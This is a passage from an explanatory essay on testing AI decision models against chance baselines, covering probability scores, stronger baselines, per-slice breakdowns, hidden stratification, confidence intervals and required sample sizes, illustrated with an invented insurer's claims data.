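A model can choose well and still score worse than a uniform guess if it is too confident. In the 70% example, a uniform guess gives each outcome 50% and scores 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. A model that says success is certain has picked the likelier outcome, but it scores a worse 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. Any stated probability of success above 90% scores worse than the uniform guess, which does fairly well here because the correct probabilities are spread across both outcomes.

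A model can also pick the wrong answer and still have a lower squared error than if it had given every answer the same probability. One MMDM question asks for the probabilities of a report's score on a scale from 0 to 4, and the correct answer is one third for a score of 3 and two thirds for a score of 4. Jev wrongly rated 3 as more likely than 4, giving them 59% and 31%. Its squared error was about 0.20, compared with 0.36 for giving each of the five scores 20%.

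All 28 models beat uniform choice on the single-choice questions, yet 16 of them had a worse Soft Brier score than the uniform guess. One of the 16 was WeMM-JEV 27B, the most accurate model on single choice at 76.00%. The two scores come from different questions, so overconfidence may not be the only cause. Most of the 703 questions ask for a score on a scale, and some models may be bad at those. Whatever the cause, an insurer that plans to multiply a model's probabilities by the costs of errors should compare both the choices and the probabilities with chance.

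### Losing to random play at roulette

A score can also reward something other than good decisions, so a sensible system may lose to a random one. Ide, Blunt and Bouneffouf (2024), in *Assessing AI Utility*, proposed the Random Guesser Test, which requires any AI system to do better than random choice. They tried it on simulated roulette with 37 pockets. In each round, a player bet $1 on zero (a 1 in 37 chance of winning), a corner of four numbers (4 in 37), or even (18 in 37). The players had to learn the odds from their results.

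Four simple learning algorithms, none of them a language model, competed with a random player. The epsilon-greedy algorithm picked the bet with the best results so far 90% of the time and a random bet otherwise. Thompson sampling updated an estimate of each bet's chance of winning and sometimes tried bets whose chances were still uncertain. The other two were temporal-difference learners, which kept a running estimate of what each bet returned and picked the bet with the highest estimate.

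Ide and colleagues simulated 10,000 sessions for each player, first with 50 rounds and then with 500. A session was a success if the player did not end with a loss. The random player succeeded most often in both cases, in roughly 40% of the 50-round sessions.

Ide and colleagues attribute this to risk. The random player bet on zero a third of the time, whereas they calculate that Thompson sampling would favour zero only about 5% of the time and a bet on even about 76% of the time. On a standard wheel, which pays 35 to 1 on zero, every bet loses 1/37 of the stake on average, so a player who makes 500 bets of $1 has an expected loss of $13.51 whichever of the three bets they choose.

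| 500 bets of $1 on a standard wheel | Always zero | Always even |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $13.51 | $13.51 |
| Chance of ending without a loss | 48% | 29% |
| Chance of losing more than $100 | 30% | almost none |

Someone who only wants to avoid ending with a loss should prefer zero, and someone who can't afford to lose $100 should prefer even. Both have the same expected value, so by that standard every choice has a regret of 0. On a fair wheel, losing to the random player reflects a different attitude to risk rather than bad decisions.

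Ide and colleagues list a payout of 36 on zero, which would give that bet an expected value of 0 instead of the −0.027 they state. If their simulation used that payout, zero was slightly better than the other bets, and part of the random player's lead came from choosing it more often.

A second experiment comes closer to testing decisions. For 100 rounds, the wheel landed on zero twice as often, so a $1 bet on zero had an expected profit of about $1 and avoiding it was a mistake. Thompson sampling seems to have taken some advantage of the change, but it still went bankrupt sooner than the random player. Time to bankruptcy also depends on how much risk a player takes, so measuring regret would have been a cleaner test.

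### Stronger baselines

Uniform random choice is a weak baseline. Other methods that use almost no information about a case can do much better, and a model should beat those too.

One baseline always gives the most common answer. Suppose that paying is right in 42 of the insurer's 60 claims under the new rule. Paying every claim without reading it would then be right 70% of the time, so the model's 55% would be below this baseline, although above the uniform one. When every case has the same k options, the most common answer is right in at least 1/k of the cases, so this baseline is never lower than the uniform one. The tester should find the most common answer in a separate set of cases, because taking it from the test itself gives the baseline information that the model didn't have.

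Always picking the first option is a useful check on how the testers wrote the cases, because they may have put the right answer first and forgotten to shuffle the options. This strategy would then score far above 1/k, and so might a model biased towards the first option.

A third baseline is a simple rule, such as "refuse every claim without a receipt". If the rule scores as well as the model, the cases may not require the skill the tester wants to measure. In Vatsa and Eiers' study, for example, a controller with no language model solved most of the tasks with faulty phones. Shen and colleagues looked for shortcuts by showing a model the options without the situation or the question, and excluded cases with shortcuts they could not remove.

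*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) includes a scale for rating how easily an agent could pass a task by guessing. A rating of 0 means that guessing is practically impossible, as when the task is to write working code. A rating of 2 means that guessing, with or without help from surface features, would succeed at least 10% of the time. A rating of 3 means that there is also clear evidence that the model guessed its way to the answer. All four kinds of claim in the insurer's test would rate at least 2, since the lowest uniform baseline is 20%.

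A tester who tries several versions of a model and reports the best one needs another baseline. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, compare the best of t prompts with the best of t random guessers. One guesser's number of right answers on n cases follows a binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count when every answer has the same chance of being right. If F(k) is the probability that one guesser gets at most k right, the probability that all t guessers do so is F(k)^t. The expected number of right answers for the best of them is therefore

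Σ (1 − F(k)^t), for k from 0 to n − 1.

With 100 cases and two options each, one random guesser is expected to get 50% right, and the best of ten is expected to get 57.5%. The difference is much smaller on larger tests. With 1,000 cases, it would take more than 10,000 guessers for the best to reach 57.5%.

Yauney and Mimno tried this on six small language models and 16 multiple-choice tasks, using up to 200 prompts. The best prompt beat the ordinary random baseline in 255 of 288 experiments. In 56 of those (22%), it did not beat the best of an equal number of random guessers, one for each prompt tried. The models are old and the experimenters had compressed them, so the 22% is weak evidence about current systems, but the calculation applies to any model.

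On the insurer's 40 claims for the new asset, a random guesser would get 8 right on average, and the best of ten guessers would get about 12. Suppose the insurer rewrites the model's instructions ten times and the best version gets 12 right. The rate has doubled from the original 15% to 30%, but the best of ten guessers would do about as well by luck. This comparison may be slightly harsh on the model, because ten versions of one model tend to make similar choices and so are less likely to produce a lucky result than ten independent guessers.

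The stronger baseline applies only to the cases used to choose the best version. If the insurer then tests that version once on 40 new claims, the ordinary baseline of 8 applies again.

### How language models guess

A language model that has no information about which option is right rarely picks uniformly at random. Ding, Jin and Ji (2026), in *Bongard*, asked eight chat models 18 questions about fair random events, such as tossing a coin, rolling a die or drawing a card's suit, 40 times each. For a coin toss, four models answered "heads" all 40 times. Asked to roll a ten-sided die, seven of the eight answered "7" in 95–100% of trials.

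Decision models can also favor one side of a fair coin. Jev gave heads a probability of 0.80. Bongard, the decision model that Ding and colleagues developed, gave heads and tails 0.500 each, but its training had included questions with exact probabilities for known random processes. Its result for a familiar case like a fair coin therefore doesn't show that it would spread its probabilities evenly over the options for an unfamiliar insurance claim.

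If the tester shuffles the options, a model that guesses by always choosing the same position, such as the first, still scores 1/k on average. Shuffling does not help if the model always guesses the same answer. A model that always refuses when it doesn't know will be right as often as refusing is right. On the new asset, that could be 5% of claims or 60%, and neither figure would mean that the model knew anything about them. The insurer should therefore list how often the model chose each option. If it refused 38 of the 40 claims, always refusing is a more relevant comparison than random choice.

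Models may also follow a hidden rule when they are supposed to pick at random, which can make their choices predictable to anyone who knows the rule. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026), a model named Sol had to select a small random share of requests for review. Among 1,008 new requests, it selected 17 of the 18 whose identification numbers were in the lowest 1% of the range, and none of the other 990.

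When the experimenters added a random number to each request, four models followed it in 383 of 384 answers. A tester who needs a random baseline should therefore generate the picks with ordinary software rather than ask a language model to guess.

### Scores below chance

A model that scores below chance may be applying a wrong rule consistently, so it has not necessarily learned less than one that scores at chance. Suppose a new rule reverses the right decision in 80% of the claims it covers. A model that follows the old rule perfectly would get 20% of those claims right, compared with 50% from tossing a coin. If each claim has two options, the insurer could get 80% right by doing the opposite of what the model recommends, though correcting the model's instructions would be more sensible.

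With five options, a wrong answer is much less informative. The model was wrong on 34 of the 40 claims for the new asset. Picking at random among the four options it did not choose would be right on 34/4 = 8.5 claims on average, barely more than the 8 expected from picking at random among all five.

Test writers can make low scores more likely by choosing tempting wrong options. Shen and colleagues based their wrong options on identifiable errors, such as applying an expired rule. A model that partly understands a question may pick such an option more often than a random chooser would.

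A score far below chance may also come from an error in the test. If the answer key reverses the labels "pay" and "refuse", a perfect model scores 0%. The insurer should therefore have an expert check some of the answers in the key before blaming the model.

Failed requests can also lower the model's score, because MMDM counts them as wrong. A random chooser always returns an answer, so it never loses points this way. The insurer should report how often its model returned no usable decision.

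Missing information is another possible cause. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained language models to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. They then replaced the details of what participants saw and the feedback they received with generic placeholders. This removed 75.7% of what the models had gained from training and pushed them below chance, probably because they still made confident predictions without the information that had justified them. The insurer's model could be affected in the same way if the insurer's software fails to pass on the documents attached to a claim.

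Finally, the result may be noise. A random guesser gets 6 or fewer of the insurer's 40 new-asset claims right about 29% of the time, so the model's score of −0.06 is weak evidence that it is worse than chance. A separate calculation is needed to show how far a small sample can mislead, and it matters just as much for the 33 right decisions out of 60 under the new rule.

### When beating chance is not enough

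Random choice is a very low standard, and a model can beat it while still making expensive errors. Suppose a better model got 20 of the 40 new-asset claims right. Its chance-adjusted score would be 0.38, clearly above chance. But each error costs 20 times as much as an average car error, so its 20 errors would cost as much as 400 average car errors, about seven times the loss on all 700 car claims.

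The chance-adjusted score doesn't measure how serious the errors are, or how well the insurer's staff would have decided the same claims. A score of 0.38 would be far too low for deciding whether to pay for someone's destroyed roof, but a model with the same score may be useful for suggesting which of five departments should receive a letter, because a clerk can quickly forward a misdirected letter.

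## Breaking the average down by use case

Adjusting the insurer's average for chance still gave 0.80, although the model did no better than guessing on two of the four kinds of claim. The average can't reveal this because each slice counts only by its share of the cases:

0.70 × 92% + 0.20 × 85% + 0.06 × 55% + 0.04 × 15% = 64.4% + 17.0% + 3.3% + 0.6% = 85.3%.

Claims on the new kind of asset contribute only 0.6 percentage points to the average. The average would fall to 84.7% if the model got all 40 of them wrong and rise to 88.7% if it got them all right. A fall from perfect to 15% accuracy on these claims lowers the average by 3.4 points, about as much as a five-point fall on car claims.

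Use cases with thin training data are usually rare in a random test sample too, so the cases where the model is most likely to fail affect its average score least. Badhe and colleagues report that the gains from larger models and more data are concentrated on common facts, so the average can rise from one version of a model to the next while rare cases improve little.

### A lower average and a smaller loss

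Suppose the insurer tests a second model on the same 1,000 claims. The table uses the error costs set earlier: 1 for car and household claims, 5 for claims under the new rule and 20 for claims on the new asset.

| Kind of claim (invented data) | Cases | First model, right | Second model, right | First model, loss | Second model, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 700 | 644 (92%) | 609 (87%) | 56 | 91 |
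| Household | 200 | 170 (85%) | 160 (80%) | 30 | 40 |
| Under a rule one month old | 60 | 33 (55%) | 45 (75%) | 135 | 75 |
| On a kind of asset never insured before | 40 | 6 (15%) | 22 (55%) | 680 | 360 |
| All claims | 1,000 | 853 (85.3%) | 836 (83.6%) | 901 | 566 |

The second model gets 67 of the 100 claims with thin data right, compared with 39 for the first, and its loss is 37% smaller. But anyone choosing by the average would pick the first model.

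This result doesn't depend much on the exact costs. The second model makes 45 more errors on car and household claims and 28 fewer on the other two kinds. It has the smaller loss whenever an error on either of those two kinds costs more than about 1.6 times (45/28) as much as a car error.

### Other ways to combine the slices

A tester who wants a single number can combine the same results in several ways.

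| Summary | First model | Second model | What it conceals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all cases | 85.3% | 83.6% | Failures on rare kinds of claim |
| Equal weight for each kind of claim | 62% | 74% | How common each kind is |
| Worst-slice score | 15% | 55% | Performance on every other slice |
| 5th percentile of cases | 55% | 75% | How bad the lowest 5% are |
| Cost-weighted loss | 901 | 566 | Which errors cause the loss, and how uncertain their costs are |

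Giving each kind of claim equal weight prevents car claims from dominating the score, but the result depends on how the tester divides the claims. If the insurer split car claims into collisions, thefts and broken windows, and the first model scored 92% on each, its equal-weight score would rise from 62% to 72% with the same decisions. Equal weights also give a kind with 40 claims as much influence as one with 700, so a few lucky decisions in the smaller group can noticeably change the score.

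The *worst-slice score* is the lowest score among the slices examined. It suits an insurer that can't accept failure on any kind of claim. But a useless model that got 20% right on every kind would beat the first model by this measure. The score also depends on where the tester draws the boundaries between slices. Merging the new asset with household claims would create a slice with 176 right decisions out of 240, or 73%, and raise the first model's worst-slice score from 15% to 55%. If the number of options differs between slices, the tester should compare chance-adjusted scores.

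A low percentile is less sensitive to one extreme slice. To calculate it, the tester sorts the cases by the model's rate on their kind of claim and reads off the rate at, say, the lowest 5%. For the first model, the lowest 4% of cases are those on the new asset, so the 5th percentile skips this worst failure and gives 55%, the rate on claims under the new rule. Percentiles are more useful with many slices of similar importance, such as 200 branch offices, where the lowest score may come from one office with six claims.

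Cost-weighted loss comes closest to measuring what the insurer cares about, if the costs are roughly right. But the same loss could come from hundreds of small errors or a few large ones, and the insurer may be able to absorb only the small ones.

The full table leaves out the least information, and it shows that the first model is better on common claims and the second on claims with thin data. An insurer that used each model where it did better would get 881 decisions right with a loss of 521, which beats both models on both measures. Part of that advantage may be luck, because the insurer would be using the same cases to choose the better model and to score it. The table also doesn't settle which model to buy, and readers of a table with 200 rows may pick the row that supports what they already wanted. The insurer should therefore name the summary it will use for the decision before it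 sees the scores, and publish the full table too.

### When the average is the right number

The average is the right number to use when the errors are about equally serious, the test has the same mix of cases as real use, and only the total matters. Suppose a clerk checks every decision before it takes effect and takes ten minutes to correct each wrong one, whichever claim it is on. The first model needs 147 corrections per 1,000 claims and the second needs 164, so the first saves the clerk nearly three hours.

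The average also uses all 1,000 cases, so it is more precise than the rate on any one slice. It works well for comparing two versions of a model on a single narrow use case, where there is little to break down. It is no longer the right number to use if the mix of claims changes.

### Failures in slices nobody recorded

A table can contain only the slices that someone thought to record. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) showed how much such a table can miss in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They use *hidden stratification* to mean unrecognised groups of cases within one label. For example, "lung cancer" covers tumours that look quite different on a scan.

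One of the models they examined was trained to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that it rates a random image with the condition above a random image without it. Chance is 0.5 and perfect is 1, and the model's overall AUC was 0.87. A radiologist reviewed its errors and found that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in patients without a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. Oakden-Rayner then labelled the test images by whether the patient had a chest drain.

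| Collapsed lungs in the test | Share of these cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| With a chest drain | 80% | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 20% | 0.77 |

Patients with a drain are already being treated, while an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal, so the model was worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis. It had probably learned to rely on the drain. This is a *spurious correlation*, a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but isn't a sound reason for it.

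Another model found 98.1% of the 643 hip fractures in its test, but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle fractures and 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures (breaks in the neck of the thigh bone). Judging by these percentages, the model missed roughly 12 fractures, and about 7 of them were cervical, although cervical fractures made up 13% of the total.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues identified rarity, inaccurate labels, subtle signs and spurious correlations as causes of poor performance, so a weak slice is not proof of thin training data.

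These models are old, but researchers describe the problem as current. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically important failures don't always correlate with the patient and equipment details that developers have on record. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that image properties missing from clinical logs can reduce performance.

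### Similar averages, different weakest domains

*Where Detectors Fail* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares systems that judge whether a social-media post with a picture is fake news. One of its data sets, Weibo21, contains 9,074 Chinese posts in nine domains, from 2,615 about society down to 339 about the military and 236 about science. To test the effect of these unequal amounts, the researchers also built a balanced version with 1,282 to 1,627 posts per domain. The table shows three of the systems, including the researchers' own, EGMD.

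| | MMDFND | DAMMFND | EGMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data: average | 88.65% | 91.58% | 91.63% |
| Original data: weakest domain | 75.00% (science) | 86.96% (military) | 89.66% (disaster) |
| Original data: science | 75.00% | 94.12% | 96.43% |
| Balanced data: average | 91.56% | 91.34% | 92.80% |
| Balanced data: weakest domain | 89.74% (society) | 85.00% (health) | 90.57% (health) |
| Balanced data: science | 91.10% | 87.43% | 95.81% |

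On the original data, DAMMFND and EGMD have nearly the same average score, but their scores on their weakest domains differ by 2.70 percentage points. MMDFND averages 88.65%, with scores ranging from 75.00% on science to 97.37% on the military. These two domains have the fewest posts, so the amount of data can't fully explain the difference.

On the balanced data, which had more than five times as many science posts, MMDFND's score on science rose by 16 points, DAMMFND's fell by nearly 7 and EGMD's hardly changed. Feng and colleagues conclude that the amount of data contributes to the differences between domains but does not fully explain them. However, their experiment changed the test posts as well as the training posts, and the original science scores are based on few posts. For example, MMDFND's 75.00% and EGMD's 96.43% would fit 21 and 27 right answers out of 28, a difference of six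 posts.

Feng and colleagues trained EGMD with the aim of giving every domain equal importance, whatever its size. To report how evenly a system performs, they compare its error rates in each domain d with its overall rates:

disparity = Σ |FPR − FPR(d)| + Σ |FNR − FNR(d)|,

where FPR is the share of real posts that the system calls fake, FNR is the share of fake posts that it calls real, and the sums run over the domains. A domain with unusually *few* errors increases the disparity as much as one with unusually many, so this measure can't replace the worst-slice score.

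They also combine accuracy and disparity into one score, 0.8 × accuracy + 0.2 × e^(−2 × disparity), but don't base their main conclusions on it. That is wise, because systems with nearly equal scores can differ widely in their weakest domains. In their results on another data set, Weibo, FSRU and MiMOE-FND score 0.7598 and 0.7608, but their accuracies in their weakest domains are 74.44% and 87.72%.

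### Many criteria met, few tasks completed

An average can also hide failures within each task. Suppose two models each meet 80% of the criteria in a test. One might meet every criterion on four out of five tasks and none on the other, while the second model meets only 80% of the criteria on each task and so completes no task fully.

AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, reports both kinds of result. It has 91 tasks in four simulated office projects, such as writing a board presentation from hundreds of emails, chat messages and spreadsheets. *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of the criteria when the benchmark launched in June 2026, but met *every* criterion on only 3% of tasks. On 31 tasks, no model met more than half of the criteria. The share of criteria met is more informative if a colleague will finish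 the report anyway, but the 3% is more relevant if one missing figure makes the report unusable.

Artificial Analysis also broke the results down by the number of files a model had to read to meet a criterion. The strongest group of models met about 55% of the criteria that needed only the prompt and about 40% of those that needed five or more files. This breakdown groups criteria by difficulty and does not measure how familiar the tasks were.

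The benchmark's headline score combines the criteria with ratings of analysis and presentation, which come from comparing pairs of answers. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports combined scores of 1,720 for Claude Opus 5 and 1,505 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On presentation alone, GPT-5.6 Sol was ahead by 1,666 to 1,628, so the combined score would mislead a company that mainly wants attractive slides. Newer models have since taken the top places, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 first in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, and the 3% figure may also be out of date.

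### Accuracy on the line

Breaking down the results would matter less for choosing between models if the model that did best on familiar cases also did best on unfamiliar ones. Researchers have often found this pattern. They measure many models on familiar and unfamiliar data and plot one accuracy against the other, and the points fall close to a rising line. They call this *accuracy on the line*. Formally, for some slope a and a small tolerance ε, every model satisfies

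|Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) − a × Φ⁻¹(unfamiliar accuracy)| ≤ ε.

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where gaining a point is harder. If a is positive, the two accuracies rise together, and if it is negative, one falls as the other rises.

The pattern is useful because right answers for unfamiliar cases are expensive to collect. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) describes a method that doesn't need them. A tester measures how often pairs of models agree. Where accuracy follows a line, agreement follows one with the same slope and intercept, so the tester can estimate accuracy on the unfamiliar cases from agreement alone. When the data contain a spurious correlation, however, both patterns bend into a moon shape, with agreement above accuracy, so an estimate based on agreement would probably be too high.

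Even with a perfect line, a model can do better on one kind of data than on the other. Only the ranking of models has to be the same on both. The insurer's two models break this pattern, because the one that is better on car claims is worse on the new asset.

Real models can break the pattern too. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports exceptions that appear when researchers compare more varied models. Poor training labels are one possible cause. In an experiment with coloured images of digits, *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) found that the two accuracies rose together when few training labels were wrong, but moved in opposite directions when many were. Stopping training before the model fitted the wrong labels preserved the usual pattern. An insurer whose old files contain many bad decisions could face the same problem, since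 a model that reproduces those decisions more faithfully may do worse on new claims.

### Subsets where the pattern reverses

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that accuracy on the line can itself result from averaging. Their method, OODSelect, searches the unfamiliar data for a subset in which better models do worse:

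1. They train hundreds or thousands of different models on the familiar data and measure each one's accuracy on familiar cases held out from training.
2. They record whether each model gets each unfamiliar case right.
3. They fix the size of the subset, say 1,000 cases, and give every unfamiliar case a weight between 0 and 1. An optimiser then repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the correlation between familiar accuracy and accuracy on the subset as low as possible, while keeping the total weight close to 1,000.
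4. They calculate the correlation again with models that played no part in the search, and repeat the procedure for other sizes.

A correlation of 1 means the two accuracies rise together perfectly, and −1 means one falls as the other rises. The next table gives the largest subset found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower. The shares are calculated from the numbers of cases.

| Data set | Unfamiliar cases | Largest subset with a reversal | Share |
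|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another source | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour images, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Everyday objects (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumour images, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife photographs (Terra Incognita) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches of objects (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

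The correlation was 0.86 across all the unfamiliar chest X-rays but −0.60 in the subset of 55,000. For the wildlife photographs, it was 0.89 overall and −0.77 in a subset of up to 1,000. Many photographs in that subset showed partly hidden animals or came from infrared cameras. The photographs outside the subset looked more like the training images, with the animal in the centre in daylight.

Salaudeen and colleagues tested whether the search just collects difficult cases by selecting the cases that models most often got wrong. The correlation in that subset was near zero, while random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. They also selected the cases furthest from the training data, as measured inside an image model, but this did not find the reversals either and often gave positive correlations. Relying on distance, one of the proxies for thin data, would therefore have missed these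 failures.

A search through tens of thousands of cases for a subset with a negative correlation is likely to find one by chance. Testing the subset on other models is a good safeguard, and the result also held, though less strongly, when those models had different architectures. But the search and the test use the same cases. Without a description of what the selected cases have in common, a tester can't tell whether a new case belongs with them. Salaudeen and colleagues found some differences for the chest X-rays, where patients' records were available, but when they had AI models describe the subsets in words, the results were inconsistent.

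Models can still perform above chance when a reversal occurs, as all of them did on the selected subset of the tumour images. When Salaudeen and colleagues tested general models that take both images and text, the correlations on the selected subsets ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. They warn against reading this as robustness, because such models may have learned from both sets of data or from neither. The reversals therefore come from smaller models trained for one task, and may not occur in the strongest models of 2026.

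A benchmark can be weak if models' scores on familiar and unfamiliar data fall on a perfect line. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes related work by Salaudeen and the computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo, who call such benchmarks *misspecified*. If relying on every correlation in the training data also works on the unfamiliar data, the test can't identify the models that depend on a shortcut. Salaudeen and Koyejo recommend benchmarks without this pattern, and warn that averaging results across data sets can hide important differences between them.

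### Choosing the slices

OODSelect needs far too many models for an ordinary company, but the insurer can choose its slices in two stages. In the first stage, before the test, it creates a separate slice for every use case in the thin band. It does the same for any group of claims where errors are unusually expensive, such as car accidents with an injured passenger, even if training data are plentiful. Fixing these slices early prevents anyone from merging a weak slice with a strong one after seeing the scores.

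Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that slices chosen in advance reflect only what their author knew, and a new treatment or disease can make them obsolete. The insurer should therefore also search the model's errors for unexpected patterns.

One way to find weak slices is to read the errors, as the radiologist did with the X-rays. This can reveal surprises, but the reader may easily miss a rare pattern. Software can help by grouping cases that the model represents similarly and comparing the groups' error rates. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple version on the collapsed-lung X-rays. In the group with many errors, 17% of the images showed a drain, compared with 84% in the group with few. On X-rays of bones and joints, the same method did not separate the weak slices they already knew about. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*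 describes a more basic limit as a paradox. Training encourages a model to ignore irrelevant features such as the settings of the X-ray machine, so cases that fail because of those settings may not form a group inside the model.

Suppose the insurer reads the 30 household claims that the first model got wrong and notices that 22 had no photographs of the damage. That would mean little if most household claims lacked photographs, so the insurer counts how many claims in the whole slice lack them.

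| Household claims (invented data) | Cases | Right decisions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With photographs | 160 | 152 | 95% |
| Without photographs | 40 | 18 | 45% |
| All household claims | 200 | 170 | 85% |

The insurer found this difference by looking for one, and comparing enough features will always turn up some that differ by luck. It therefore collects 60 new household claims with photographs and 60 without. The model decides 57 of those with photographs correctly (95%) and 37 of those without (62%). The weakness is real, though apparently smaller than the first count suggested. This is common, because people tend to notice a pattern where luck has exaggerated it. The insurer adds claims without photographs to its table as a separate slice, using only the rate from the new cases. Staff can recognise these claims before the model decides them, so they can treat them differently.

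## Drawing conclusions from few test cases

The insurer retested household claims without photographs because luck may have exaggerated the weakness it first saw. Luck also affects the scores on the slices it chose in advance, especially the small ones. The scores of 15% on the new kind of asset and 55% under the new rule come from only 40 and 60 claims respectively, and other samples of the same size would probably have given different scores.

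### The Wilson interval

A *confidence interval* is a range of true rates that fit a test result reasonably well. Over many tests, about 95% of the 95% intervals contain the true rate. For an observed rate p on n cases, the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 6 right decisions out of 40, p is 0.15, so the interval is

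(0.198 ± 0.121) / 1.096, or 7.1% to 29.1%.

| Kind of claim (invented data) | Right decisions | Rate | 95% interval | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 644 of 700 | 92% | 89.8–93.8% | 25% |
| Household | 170 of 200 | 85% | 79.4–89.3% | 25% |
| Under a rule one month old | 33 of 60 | 55% | 42.5–66.9% | 50% |
| On a kind of asset never insured before | 6 of 40 | 15% | 7.1–29.1% | 20% |

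The last two intervals include the random baseline, so the insurer has not shown that the model beats chance on either kind of claim, or that it only matches chance. The true rate under the new rule could be slightly worse than a coin toss, or it could be 67%, a third of the way from chance to a perfect score.

Even with slices this small, the model is almost certainly worse on the two kinds of claim with thin training data than on household claims. The top of the range for the new rule, 66.9%, is well below the bottom of the range for household claims, 79.4%. Only how far the model is from chance on those two kinds of claim remains unclear.

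The interval accounts only for chance in which claims were sampled. The true rate may also lie outside the interval if the sample leaves out disputed claims or the experts' answers contain mistakes.

### Error bars that are too short

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting every score with its *standard error*, which measures how much the score typically varies from one sample to another. For a rate,

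standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n),

and the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. For the new kind of asset, that gives 4% to 26%.

This interval relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. With only 40 cases, the approximation can be badly wrong. If the model had got no claims right, the standard error would be 0 and the interval would shrink to the single point 0%, as if the insurer could be certain that the model never decides such a claim well. The Wilson interval for the same result is 0% to 8.8%. With three right decisions, the usual interval would start below zero, at −0.7%.

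Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, used simulations to measure how often confidence intervals contain the true rate. They drew 100 true rates at random and simulated 200 tests for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 cases). At 100 cases, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and it did so less often on smaller tests. The Wilson interval stayed close to its stated level at every size.

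A Bayesian interval did the same. It starts by treating every true rate as equally likely, then updates on the results. For 6 out of 40, it also runs from about 7% to 29%.

Bowyer and colleagues agree with Miller that scores need error bars and that his formula works on tests with thousands of cases. They don't say how many cases a test needs before the formula is safe to use. They recommend the alternatives for tests of any size, because these are just as easy to compute and no worse on large tests.

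### How many cases a test needs

Before collecting more claims, the insurer can calculate how many it needs to tell a given true rate from chance. It has to choose two risks. Suppose it accepts a 5% chance of concluding that a model beats chance when the model is only guessing, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a model that really is better. Statisticians call this a one-sided 5% test with 80% power. For a random baseline b and a true rate r, the test needs about

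n = ((1.645 × √(b(1 − b)) + 0.84 × √(r(1 − r))) / (r − b))² cases.

| Random baseline | True rate | Cases, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 420 |
| 20% | 30% | 110 |
| 20% | 40% | 30 |
| 50% | 55% | 620 |
| 50% | 60% | 150 |
| 50% | 70% | 40 |

Halving the distance between a model's true accuracy and chance roughly quadruples the number of cases needed to tell them apart. If the model's true accuracy under the new rule is 55%, as it scored in the test, the insurer would need about 620 claims to distinguish it from a coin toss, ten times as many as it has.

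On the new kind of asset, a model would have to get at least 13 of the 40 claims right to pass a one-sided 5% test. A model with a true rate of 30% would pass only about 42% of the time, so we could conclude little about a model that failed.

Showing that a model is *no better* than chance takes even more cases. The insurer first has to choose the largest difference from chance it would ignore, say 5 percentage points. With two options and 385 cases, the 95% interval is about 10 points wide, so it would fit between 45% and 55% only if the model scored almost exactly 50%. A realistic test would need considerably more cases.

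### Related cases count as fewer

These calculations assume that the cases are independent. If one storm damages 20 of one beekeeper's insured hives, the model will probably decide all 20 claims well or all 20 badly, so the insurer learns little more about the model than it would from one claim.

A common correction is the *design effect*. If each source supplies m cases, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same source (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are always the same), then

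design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

and the sample is worth about n divided by this number. Suppose the 40 claims on the new kind of asset came from ten customers with four claims each, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 2.5, so the 40 claims are worth about 16. Using 16 in the Wilson formula widens the interval from 7–29% to about 5–39%.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small language model on problems from GSM-Symbolic, which generates many versions of a problem from each of its school mathematics templates. When Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from 100 different templates, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 9.2 points when the 100 problems came from only ten templates. The usual 95% intervals were about equally wide in both cases, but with ten templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

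The correlation between versions of a template was about 0.74, so by the formula the 100 problems from ten templates were worth only about 13 problems drawn at random. But on SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark, the correlation between tasks from the same software project was only about 0.04, and forty tasks from two projects were worth about 26 drawn at random.

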